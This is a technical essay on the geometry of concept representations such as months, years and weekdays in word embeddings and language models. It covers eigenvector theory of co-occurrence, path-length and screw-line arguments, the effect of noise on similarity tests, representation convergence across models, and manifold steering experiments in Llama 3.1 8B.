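Σⱼ C(dist(xᵢ, xⱼ)) cos(kxⱼ) = Σₐ C(dist(0, a)) cos(k(xᵢ + a)) = [Σₐ C(dist(0, a)) cos(ka)] × cos(kxᵢ)

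The first step replaces xⱼ with xᵢ + a, which works because the loop looks the same from every position. The second expands the cosine, and the sine terms cancel because C has the same value at a and −a. Multiplying the wave by the matrix therefore only rescales it, so the wave is an eigenvector. So is sin(kx), with the same eigenvalue. The principal components of the word vectors are therefore pairs of waves, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

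The sizes of the waves depend on C. For months and years in Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly like exp(−d/σ), where σ controls how quickly it fades. On a loop they add up this function over all laps, because a text that mentions April and January may mean the January before or the one after. With many words, the eigenvalue for wave n is then

∫ exp(−|x|/σ) cos(kx) dx = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²)

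where the integral runs over the whole line. Apart from a constant coordinate, the vector for position x is

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …), with aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²kₙ²)) and kₙ = πn

Each pair contributes aₙ² cos(kₙd) to the inner product of two words, which again depends only on their distance.

The first pair traces a circle, and the higher harmonics add ripples. If σ is 0.5, or three months on a yearly loop, the first four amplitudes are 0.54, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.16. A plot of the two largest components shows only the circle. The third component is one of the second harmonic's pair. It rises and falls twice a year, which bends the loop into a saddle shape, like the rim of a Pringle. This explains the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw when they plotted the months in three dimensions.

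Years have a beginning and an end, so their waves complete a non-integer number of cycles, but the amplitudes follow the same formula. Centring (subtracting the average vector) also matters more for years, because it makes similarity depend on position as well as distance. On a loop, it removes only the constant coordinate.

### Fits to word embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The predicted curves matched the embeddings of the months, the 365 dates (with "January 1" treated as one word) and the years from 1700 to 2020. The theory gave the right frequencies and relative amplitudes, but usually the wrong overall scale, which they attribute to the negative eigenvalues. The curve for years also has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia contains so much text about those years that they break the symmetry.

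Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit for months in a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. They averaged the co-occurrence of all pairs of months the same distance apart, and these averages predicted the co-occurrence of individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. After rotation to align them, the first four components of the month vectors had an average cosine of 0.96 with the predicted components, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels.

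They also extended the theory to other symmetries. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the components should be spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of waves. They found these harmonics in the expected order in five of seven language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, a 2026 paper, extends the co-occurrence account to hierarchical concepts.

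The evidence from language models is less exact. Karkada and colleagues plotted Gemma 2 2B's vectors for months and years and found shapes close to the predicted ones. But Gemma processes years digit by digit, and its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar because those years share their last two digits. Similarity in Gemma therefore depends on more than the gap between years.

Language models also adapt their vectors to the context. The vector for "May" lies off the month circle because the word is also a verb. When the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, its vector moved towards the circle over successive layers of Gemma. A table of word counts can't explain this change.

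Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied how the average vector for each token changes through the layers of models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. They predicted these changes from the average attention between each token and every other token. Predictions based on co-occurrence were less accurate. Average attention was strongly correlated with co-occurrence, which may be why the effects of word counts are so clear in large models.

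### Deleting the link between months

If the month circle came only from months appearing together, removing that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which made every month–month entry of M* zero. They describe this as removing all sentences that mention two months, although they edited the matrix, not the text. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a 25,000-word vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products nearly matched the deleted entries.

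The explanation is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each seasonal word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + h(t − tᵢ)), where h is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

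Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K(Δ) is the average of h(u)h(u + Δ) over all times u. Translation symmetry now follows from a shared hidden variable, the season, and no longer needs a separate assumption.

The hidden variable also explains why the circle remains after the deletion. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, the number of seasonal words. The deletion changes only a 12-by-12 block, so it barely affects the leading eigenvectors when N is large. Compression is essential because it makes the vectors keep mainly the patterns that many words share. With unlimited dimensions, they could also reproduce the zeros.

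Karkada and colleagues then reduced the vocabulary to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month–month entries, and recovered the circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months were in the wrong order. The similarity of January and February therefore reflects the words that both occur with throughout the vocabulary.

### Correlated features and limited space

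*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation based on superposition. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia, and trained a small network to compress this list and rebuild it. Interference between features can help the network when the features are correlated, although accounts of superposition usually treat it as noise that the network has to suppress. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of one raises the network's output for the other, which often does occur in the same passage. With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle.

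The circle depended on a limited number of dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the month vectors became perpendicular, and their similarities no longer followed the calendar. The first ten Roman numerals kept their order up to a higher number of dimensions. In Karkada's theory, by contrast, the circle is present even with unlimited dimensions, because word2vec has to reproduce the co-occurrences themselves, whereas Prieto's network only has to reproduce the list of words. The geometry of a language model could also depend on how many dimensions it has for a concept and what it uses the concept for.

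A network can also arrange values by distance because its task requires their coordinates, even when the data contain no correlations to copy. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another, with each pair of cities occurring only once so that there were no such correlations. The network learned a map, from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the map, and to 22% when they removed those directions instead.

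### A kink at zero

The exponential formula conflicts with the path-length theorem. The calculation below combines the results of Karkada and colleagues with those of Modell and colleagues, and appears in neither paper. If similarity is exp(−d/σ), then as a function of squared distance s = d² it is

g(s) = exp(−√s/σ), with slope g′(s) = −exp(−√s/σ) / (2σ√s)

As s approaches zero, the slope goes to minus infinity, so the theorem's constant √(−2g′(0)) is not finite. This happens because exp(−|x|/σ) has a sharp corner at x = 0. Near that corner, similarity falls like 1 − d/σ, so the curve is infinitely long, as in the earlier example of 1 − d.

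The older theory has the same limitation. For similarities that depend only on the difference between positions, Whiteley and colleagues' result requires a function with two continuous derivatives. *Manifold structure in graph embeddings* (Rubin-Delanchy, 2020) showed that with less smoothness, positions on a line can produce vectors that fill a set of dimension up to two. The exponential function reaches dimension two. Dividing the loop into n equal steps gives straight segments with lengths proportional to 1/√n, so halving their length takes four times as many segments, just as halving the width of square tiles takes four times as many to cover a surface.

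The Fourier form shows where the extra length comes from. As x increases at a constant rate, harmonic n adds

aₙ²kₙ² = 2σkₙ² / (1 + σ²kₙ²)

to the squared speed of the vector, which approaches 2/σ for large n. The ripples get smaller, but they also get faster, and the two effects cancel. With N harmonics, the squared speed is about 2N/σ, so path length grows roughly like √N. The table compares this with a smooth alternative, the Gaussian function exp(−d²/2σ²). In both cases σ is 0.5, and the vectors include the constant coordinate and have length one.

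| Harmonics kept | Length of loop, exponential | Length of loop, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 24.8 | 4.0 |

Keeping only a few components restores the smooth case. Each term aₙ² cos(kₙd) is a smooth function of d², like the similarity on the constant-speed arc, so g′(0) is finite and negative for any finite sum of these terms. The theorem then applies, but its constant depends on how many harmonics the researcher keeps. Modell and colleagues projected their text embeddings onto the first few principal components, which would remove any kink. The cut should not split a harmonic's pair of waves, because keeping only one of them makes similarity depend on position as well as distance, as in the saddle. Such a split could explain part of the mismatch they found for dates far apart.

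The kink may not exist in real text. Twelve months allow at most six harmonics, and co-occurrences between months give no information about distances shorter than a month. The exponential formula also fails for the entries that pair a month with itself, which are the only ones at distance zero. In the hidden-variable model, K has a kink if a word appears and vanishes abruptly, but not if words come into and go out of season gradually. Karkada and colleagues assume a smooth K in that model. The true function could therefore look exponential at distances of a month or more and still be rounded at shorter distances.

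The two standard tests would probably miss a kink. On noiseless exponential vectors, similarity is an exact function of distance, so ξ is close to 1 for a large sample. Evenly spaced values also have vectors that are equally far from their neighbours, so the length of a path through each value in turn is proportional to the candidate distance, and r is 1.

A better check is to compare the squared straight-line distance between values one step apart and two steps apart. For closely spaced values, the squared distance should roughly quadruple on a smooth curve but only double on an exponential one. Independent noise adds the same amount to both measurements, so a third step size is needed to tell a noisy smooth curve from an exponential one. Another check uses the neighbour graph. If its edges span m steps instead of one, the estimated path length falls by a factor of about √m on the exponential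 curve but hardly changes on a smooth curve with closely spaced values.

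## What local and global results each establish

Similarity can follow distance in several senses, and each standard statistic supports only some of them. The table lists five claims from weakest to strongest. Each claim implies the ones above it if values and vectors correspond continuously and one to one, and g is smooth at zero with a negative slope. The last column gives a curve that satisfies the claim in its row but not the one below.

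| Claim | Statistic that bears on it | Satisfies it, but not the claim below |
|---|---|---|
| Same order: the vectors lie along a curve in the order of the values | Kendall's or Spearman's correlation between value and position along the curve | the arc that speeds up |
| Constant rate: as two values approach each other, straight-line distance divided by candidate distance approaches the same number k everywhere | path length against candidate distance; the spacing of neighbours from one end of the concept to the other | the saddle-shaped loop, followed at constant speed |
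| Exact function of distance within ε (the second hypothesis) | plot, ξ and Spearman's correlation for near pairs only | no line or loop in finitely many dimensions |
| Function of distance at all ranges | ξ over all pairs | the two-frequency loop described below |
| Decreasing function at all ranges | Spearman's correlation over all pairs, which should be close to −1 | |

"Same order" is the weakest claim in the table, even though it covers the whole concept. The second hypothesis covers only near pairs but requires much more of them. Modell and colleagues reported coefficients for order, for path lengths and for the similarities of all pairs together, but none for near pairs alone. For the second hypothesis, they relied on how the plot looked.

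### What the path-length theorem needs

The path-length theorem requires only the constant rate. Its proof adds up many short steps, and the sum is correct whenever the straight-line distance between close values differs from k·d by an arbitrarily small fraction of d. The proof does not need the function g, so a straight line in the indirect test supports a constant rate but not the second hypothesis.

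A map of places illustrates the gap between the two. Give the place with coordinates x and y the vector

φ(x, y) = (cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y)/√2

The cosine similarity of two places is then the average of cos Δx and cos Δy, where Δx and Δy are the differences in their coordinates. For close places this is about 1 − d²/4 in every direction, so every path on the map is scaled to 0.707 times its original length, and the indirect test gives r = 1. But the exact similarity depends on direction at every distance above zero, so the second hypothesis fails for any ε. Two places at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.770 if one is due east of the other and 0.760 if it is north-east. At distance 3 the values are 0.005 and −0.52.

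### What ξ over all pairs measures

Modell and colleagues describe ξ as a measure of the "global strength of functional dependence", so it can reveal little about near pairs. Two imaginary cases for the years 1900 to 1999 illustrate this. In both, the 945 pairs of years up to ten years apart are all more similar than the other 4,005 pairs.

If similarity varies at random among the near pairs, which make up 19% of the total, and is an exact function of distance among the others, ξ is about 1 − 0.19², or 0.96. Only the near pairs contribute scatter, and two of them picked at random differ in similarity by a third of 19 percentile points on average. If instead the near pairs fit a function exactly and the distant ones vary at random, ξ is about 1 − 0.81², or 0.34. The coefficient over all pairs therefore doesn't show whether similarity follows distance among the near pairs.

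Distant pairs dominate Chatterjee's coefficient ξ when it is computed over all pairs, so a low ξ is poor evidence against a relation at short range. For the same reason, a high ξ doesn't show that similarity declines as distance increases from zero. ξ also approaches 1 when similarity is any function of distance, whether rising or falling, so a high value doesn't establish a decline at all.

### A loop with two frequencies

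Even an exact function at all ranges need not keep falling. Place the value z, an angle, at

φ(z) = (√0.6 cos z, √0.6 sin z, √0.4 cos 3z, √0.4 sin 3z)

This vector has length one. One pair of coordinates goes round a circle once while the other goes round three times. The cosine similarity of two values at circular distance d is

0.6 cos d + 0.4 cos 3d

| Distance d | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
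| Cosine similarity | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −1 |

Values 120 degrees apart are more similar than values 60 degrees apart, but both hypotheses still hold exactly, with no limit on ε. For small d, similarity is about 1 − 2.1d², so g′(0) is −2.1 and every path on the loop is √4.2, or 2.05, times as long as the matching path through the concept. For a large, evenly spaced sample without noise, ξ is close to 1 and r is 1. Only Spearman's correlation, at about −0.8, gives any sign that similarity rises again at larger distances.

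A rebound in similarity at long range, such as the "ringing" that Gurnee and colleagues found in character counts, is thus not evidence against the second hypothesis. It also doesn't necessarily disturb the model's computations. The same ripples appear in the inner products that attention heads use to compare counts with line widths, but the heads pass these scores through a softmax, which exponentiates them and so gives most of the weight to the largest. The smaller peaks then have little effect. A model can therefore use a manifold to compare nearby values even if similarity doesn't fall steadily at all ranges.

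### From short range to all ranges

For a line or a loop, the second hypothesis has global consequences. If similarity is an exact function of distance within some ε, and the vectors lie in finitely many dimensions, then similarity is a function of distance at every range. The derivation below combines the hypothesis of Modell and colleagues with older mathematics, but does not appear in their paper or in the older work.

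The older mathematics concerns *screw lines*, which John von Neumann and Isaac Schoenberg studied in 1941. These are curves on which the straight-line distance between two points depends only on the gap between their positions along the curve. A helix is the best-known example. *An Introduction to Harmonic Manifolds and the Lichnerowicz Conjecture* (Kreyssig, 2010) gives a short proof that two screw lines with the same distances are congruent, meaning that a rigid motion carries one onto the other. The distances determine all the inner products between chords. If we choose enough points on each curve to form a basis, and build perpendicular axes from them in the same way, these inner products determine the coordinates of every other point. Matching points therefore have the same coordinates, and the motion that lines up the axes also lines up the curves. The proof also works for segments.

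1. **Equal segments are congruent.** Take two segments of the concept with the same length, at most ε. Each pair of values in one has the same similarity as the matching pair in the other. By Kreyssig's argument, a rotation about the origin, possibly combined with a reflection, carries the vectors of one segment onto those of the other.

2. **All short segments span the same space.** By step 1, the number of dimensions that a segment's vectors span depends only on its length. This is a whole number that cannot rise as the segment gets shorter, so below some length it stays the same. A segment below that length spans the same space as any piece of it. Neighbouring segments can overlap, and the shared piece spans the space of both, so every short segment spans the space that contains the whole curve.

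3. **One motion shifts the whole curve.** Choose a shift h. For each short segment, some rigid motion moves its vectors forward by h. The motions for two overlapping segments agree on the shared piece. That piece spans the whole space, so the two motions are identical. Continuing along the curve, we find a single motion that takes φ(z) to φ(z + h) for every z.

4. **Distant pairs must match too.** A rigid motion about the origin preserves angles. The vectors for z and z′ therefore have the same similarity as those for z + h and z′ + h, however far apart z and z′ are.

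The derivation says nothing about whether the function falls, and the two-frequency loop satisfies all four steps. Belton, Guillot and colleagues (2018), in *A panorama of positivity*, a survey that covers the work of von Neumann and Schoenberg, report that a screw line in finitely many dimensions has only finitely many frequencies, roughly half as many as there are dimensions. For vectors of length one, similarity is then a weighted average of cosines,

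w₁ cos ω₁d + w₂ cos ω₂d + …

with positive weights that add up to 1. On a loop, with d measured as an angle, the frequencies are whole numbers.

Representations of concepts with more coordinates are even more constrained. Belton and colleagues cite a theorem about representing points in a plane, or in a higher-dimensional space, by vectors with finitely many dimensions. If the distance between two vectors depends only on the distance between the points they represent, the two distances must be proportional. Unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so they cannot represent a whole plane this way. They can represent a globe, because the similarity between two unit vectors pointing to places on its surface depends only on the angle between them.

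### What the misfit for dates implies

Similarities between dates far apart did not follow the circular metric. Modell and colleagues consider this consistent with their hypothesis, which covers only near pairs. They would be right if the misfit were only a rebound in similarity, as on the two-frequency loop. But if pairs at the same long distance have different similarities, the derivation implies that the relation is only approximate even at short range, because the projected vectors lie in a few dimensions.

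The conclusion also holds when the year is treated as a set of separate days. Suppose the vectors for evenly spaced values span D dimensions, and any D consecutive vectors are linearly independent. If similarity depends only on distance for gaps of up to D steps, then it does so for all gaps. In three dimensions, an exact fit for gaps of one, two and three days would guarantee an exact fit for the whole year.

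However, the error at short range can be tiny. Compare the two-frequency loop with another one, whose similarity is

0.787 cos d + 0.213 cos 4d

Both loops have the same k. If a full turn represents a year, their similarities differ by at most 0.0008 for dates up to ten days apart, but are −1 and −0.57 for dates half a year apart. Measurements of near pairs would rarely be accurate enough to tell the two loops apart, so in practice a close fit at short range is weak evidence of how similarity behaves at long range. Likewise, ξ over all pairs can be low even when the local relation holds to three decimal places.

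More dimensions allow more frequencies, which weakens the practical constraint further. In infinitely many dimensions the constraint disappears, and Step 2 fails because shorter and shorter segments can span smaller and smaller spaces. Language models have finitely many dimensions, but a few thousand may be enough to make the exact result of little use unless the feature occupies only a few of them.

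### Concepts with only a few values

The second hypothesis is trivially true of any concept with finitely many values, because it only has to hold for some positive ε. For example, two different weekdays are at least one step apart. If ε is one half, the only pairs within ε consist of a day and itself, whose similarity is always 1. Any seven distinct vectors meet this condition, including seven that put the days in a scrambled order. The hypothesis therefore gives no information about how a model represents finite concepts.

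The hypothesis becomes testable once the researcher fixes an ε at least as large as the smallest gap. With ε equal to one step, the seven pairs of adjacent days must all have the same similarity. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found angles of 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent days (cosines of 0.72 to 0.50), so this version would hold only roughly. It also does not determine the similarities between non-adjacent days, since a seven-sided figure with equal sides can take many shapes. With ε equal to three steps, the hypothesis covers all 21 pairs and allows them only three different similarities.

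The same difficulty affects concepts we normally think of as continuous. GPT-2's vectors for the twentieth century represent 100 separate years, so an ε of half a year would make the hypothesis true however the vectors were arranged. Modell and colleagues model the years as an interval, which assumes a continuous curve through the points, but data on whole years cannot test the curve between them. A useful claim about the years therefore has to specify a range, such as "up to ten years apart". A researcher who chooses the range after seeing the plot can make it small enough for the hypothesis to pass.

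### How noise hides the behaviour at zero

The hypothesis is most specific about the shortest distances, where noise does the most damage. Suppose that the representation of each year is its ideal unit vector plus a random vector of length σ. Because such random vectors are nearly perpendicular to all the others in a high-dimensional space, they hardly change the inner product of two different years, but they raise the squared length of each vector to 1 + σ². The measured cosine for two different years is therefore about

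g(d²)/(1 + σ²)

Noise lowers the similarity between all distinct items by the same factor, but a vector's similarity with itself stays exactly 1, which leaves a gap at distance zero.

If σ is 0.3, the factor is 0.917. If the true similarity is 0.995 for consecutive years and 0.980 for years two apart, the measured values are 0.913 and 0.899. A researcher who assumes the curve starts at 1 would attribute the whole drop of 0.087 between a year and its neighbour to distance, and would estimate k as 0.42 instead of 0.1.

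Multiplying all similarities by the same factor doesn't change their order, so ξ and Spearman's correlation can't be used to detect the problem. Fitting a straight line to the cosine against d² for the near pairs, with the intercept left free, gives a better estimate of k. For the measured values above, the intercept is 0.917 and the slope is −0.00459. Dividing the slope by the intercept gives −0.005, the true g′(0), and hence k = 0.1.

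An intercept below 1 could come from noise or from a kink at zero, since either would make the fitted line start too low. Repeated measurements help to separate the two. If the researcher takes the vector for 1950 from several different sentences, the distance between the concepts is zero, so a kink doesn't affect how similar the vectors are to one another. Their similarity therefore measures the effect of noise directly.

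Averaging over many sentences reduces the noise itself. With 100 independent sentences per year, σ falls from 0.3 to 0.03 and the factor rises to 0.999. Gurnee and colleagues used such averages for their character counts. The probes they trained to read the count from single tokens were typically off by five characters, which they take as a sign of noise in the representation. At that level of noise, single tokens provide little evidence about how the model separates neighbouring counts.

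Noise can also differ between items. If a model represents rarely mentioned years less consistently, noise reduces similarity more for pairs that include such a year. Pairs at the same distance then have different similarities even if the ideal vectors satisfy the hypothesis exactly.

### Running the test on near pairs only

To test the second hypothesis within its own range, a researcher can restrict the direct test as follows:

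1. Fix the candidate metric and a cut-off, such as ten years, before looking at the similarities.
2. Keep only the pairs of distinct items within the cut-off, and rank their similarities afresh.
3. Fit the line described above, with a free intercept, and check that its slope is negative.
4. Compute ξ for the dependence on distance and Spearman's correlation for its direction.
5. Plot the similarity of neighbouring values against their position in the concept. Under a correct metric with equal steps, this plot is flat apart from noise.
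6. For a p-value, shuffle the labels of whole items, and select the near pairs again after each shuffle.
7. Repeat the analysis with larger cut-offs to see where the relation breaks down.

A fall in ξ after restricting it to near pairs may reflect the smaller number of distinct distances. The 945 near pairs of years have only ten. Suppose that every one-year pair is more similar than every two-year pair, and so on, with tiny random differences among pairs at the same distance. The order within each of the ten groups is then random, so ξ is only about 0.90. The same pattern gives 0.99 for all 4,950 pairs, which have 99 different distances, and 0.58 on average for the 21 pairs of weekdays. With so few distances, the share of the variance in similarity that lies between distance groups, rather than within them, is easier to interpret than ξ.

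Restricting the range also makes noise matter more. In the example with σ = 0.3, the measured similarities for one-year and two-year gaps differ by only 0.014. In 3,000 dimensions, random overlaps would scatter the similarities by about 0.002, well below that difference. If the feature representation occupied only six dimensions, noise of the same length would scatter them by roughly 0.04, and the near-pair ξ could be low even if the underlying relation were exact.

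The choice of metric also determines which pairs count as near. With the logarithmic distance based on 2019, a cut-off of 0.1 counts 1900 and 1911 as near, but in the 1990s it counts only years one or two apart. Most of the near pairs therefore come from early years, and the coefficients mainly describe those years. Computing the slope separately for each part of the century avoids this. If the metric is correct, the slopes should agree.

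### Do models share neighbourhoods or distances?

A related debate is about which of these properties different models share. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between image models and text models. The evidence comes from comparing how two models arrange the same set of items, so it concerns whole collections of inputs, not the values of a single concept.

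*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this convergence was an artefact. Representations with many dimensions look similar by chance when the sample is small. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours models with more layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and texts, searched all pairs of layers again for the best match after each shuffle, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

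Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with their texts. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the inner products of all pairs of items. The correction reduced the correlation between its score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. A version of kernel alignment that responds mainly to near pairs showed no agreement after the correction. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

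*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour count is local and ignores distances, whereas kernel alignment is global and depends on them. The paper added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. It generally rose with model size, as the neighbour count did, and the two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models.

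You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. Each shared link counted for

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂|/τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. The table shows how much of the original score remained on average.

| τ | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
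| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were bound to fall because the formula penalises any mismatch. You et al. put more weight on the finding that the advantage of larger models faded as the requirement was tightened. The distinction between local and global mattered only under very strict requirements. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of model pairs still agreed more than chance would explain on the distances between shared neighbours, compared with 40.2% for tree links.

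The percentages also allow a rough estimate of the mismatch. If the differences between log D₁ and log D₂ follow an exponential distribution, in which small differences are the most common, an average difference of 0.16 to 0.2 reproduces all six figures fairly well. This calculation, which ignores the correction for chance, suggests that the lengths of shared links typically differ by somewhat less than a fifth, so they agree only partially. Distances between neighbours may vary little in a high-dimensional space, so a mismatch of this size could still hide most of the differences that matter.

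The tree is also less global than its name suggests. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and at most two items can share such a link. At least half of the tree's links therefore join nearest neighbours, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links need not be long.

For a concept that forms a single curve, such a tree would capture little besides order. If a model places each year closest to the years next to it, the tree for the vectors of 100 years would consist of the 99 links between consecutive years. Two models could therefore have the same tree even if one spaced the years evenly and the other logarithmically.

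## Comparing internal distances with the model's outputs

Researchers chose all the metrics tested so far, so a poor fit may only mean that they chose the wrong one, as Modell and colleagues suspected. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead take the metric from the model by measuring how far apart its answers are. They then check whether path lengths between the model's internal vectors are proportional to path lengths between its answers.

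### Distances between output distributions

A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two representations should count as close if they lead to similar probabilities. Their results apply directly only to representations that a softmax turns straight into probabilities, such as those of the last layer.

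*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) gives another reason to distrust internal distances. If one layer stretches its vectors and the next layer undoes the stretch, the model's outputs stay the same, but the distances and angles between the stretched vectors change. For example, vectors evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.985 if they are 10 degrees apart. After a threefold stretch along the horizontal axis, the similarity is 0.998 for one such pair and 0.884 for another, so the second hypothesis fails even though the model's outputs are unchanged. Internal distances therefore depend on which of many equivalent solutions training found.

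The usual measure of the difference between two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is not a metric, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51. Wurgaft and colleagues use the *Hellinger distance*, which is a metric:

d_H(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2

Here √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, √p is a vector of length one, and the squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of √p and √q. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no possible answer in common.

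Suppose a model gives the correct day a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring day 0.1. The Hellinger distance between its output distributions is then 0.66 for days one step apart, 0.95 for two steps and 1 for three. The distance stops growing once the distributions no longer overlap, so Wurgaft and colleagues add up the lengths of short steps along a curve, as in the indirect test.

### Path lengths in Llama 3.1 8B

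The model answered four kinds of question: which day comes some days after another, the same for months, which letter comes one or two places after another, and how old Bob is if he is some years older than Alice. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Average by answer.** Take the vector at layer 28 for the last token of each prompt, and average over all prompts with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday. Average the output probabilities in the same way, with all tokens that aren't possible answers in a single "other" category.
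2. **Fit a curve to the vectors.** Reduce them to 64 principal components and draw a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages. For days and months the curve closes into a loop.
3. **Fit a curve to the outputs.** Take square roots of the averaged probabilities and draw a spline through them that stays on the unit sphere.
4. **Measure path lengths.** Cut each route into 150 pieces and add up their lengths, using straight-line distance for the vectors and Hellinger distance for the outputs.
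5. **Correlate.** Compute Pearson's r between the two sets of path lengths.

Wurgaft and colleagues also placed extra points on each route to examine the curves between the averages, using four points for weekdays and one for months and letters. They left out pairs of points on the same route between two averages, because the distance between such points covers only part of one arc, and including these pairs would inflate the correlation.

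The table shows the paper's correlations between path length in the outputs and two distances between the internal vectors, first path length and then straight-line distance. The last column is a rough estimate that does not come from the paper. It is the r we would expect if the two curves shared only the order of the answers, and the steps between neighbours varied independently on each curve with a standard deviation of 30%.

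| Task | Answers | Prompts | r, path length | r, straight line | r, order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Months | 12 | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Letters | 24 | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Ages | 91 | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.997 |

The correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers supplied the order of both when they fitted the splines. As with the years in GPT-2, the steps between neighbours also determine all the path lengths. Leaving out pairs on the same route removes only part of this dependence.

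The weekday result is more informative, since the order came from the vectors' own positions around the loop and r is well above the estimate. But if the steps varied by only 10%, the estimate would rise to 0.98. For months, the two loops may have little in common beyond the order of the months. A sharper test would check whether the neighbouring months that are furthest apart in the vectors are also furthest apart in the outputs.

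The low correlations for straight-line distance are also hard to interpret, because they compare a straight line in one space with a path in the other. In the imaginary model that gives a probability of 0.1 to each neighbouring answer, straight-line Hellinger distance correlates at only 0.24 with path length in the same output space for 91 ages, and at 0.93 for seven days. The measured correlations, 0.36 for ages and 0.89 for days, show the same pattern. Straight-line distances inside the model may therefore agree quite well with straight-line distances between its outputs.

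The averages are taken over few prompts, about ten for each age, seven for each day or month, and two for each letter. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 of a 32-layer model so that the model would have finished computing the answer, but with so few layers left, the internal and output geometry have little chance to differ. The vectors represent the answer the model is about to give, whereas Modell and colleagues studied how GPT-2 represents a year it has just read.

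In a summary for Goodfire, an interpretability company, Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal point out that the two geometries did not have to align. Picozzi's argument about stretching supports this. The second hypothesis would explain a match. If cosine similarity is a smooth function of calendar distance for both the internal vectors and the square-root outputs, the path-length theorem applies to each, so both sets of path lengths are proportional to calendar distance and therefore to each other. A match would not prove the hypothesis, because both curves could stretch the same part of the year. A researcher could test the hypothesis with an output-based distance by plotting the cosine similarity of the internal vectors against the squared path length in the outputs.

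Two further tasks used arrangements of words that the model could not have learned in training. The researchers assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder, then gave the model a 2,048-word random walk between neighbouring points. Path lengths on the fitted surfaces had a correlation of 0.99 in both cases, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for straight-line distances. Word counts from the training text cannot explain a layout that exists only in the prompt, but here too the researchers supplied each word's position when they fitted the surface.

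### Moving along the curve

Correlations cannot show whether the model uses the curve. Earlier experiments, including those in which Tiblias and colleagues added noise and Modell steered with the Manifold Probe, showed that changing certain directions changes the model's answers. Wurgaft and colleagues instead compared two routes between the same end points, the spline and a straight line. They replaced the vector at layer 28 with each of 50 points along one route, then the other, and averaged the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts.

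Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between distant days, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any single day.

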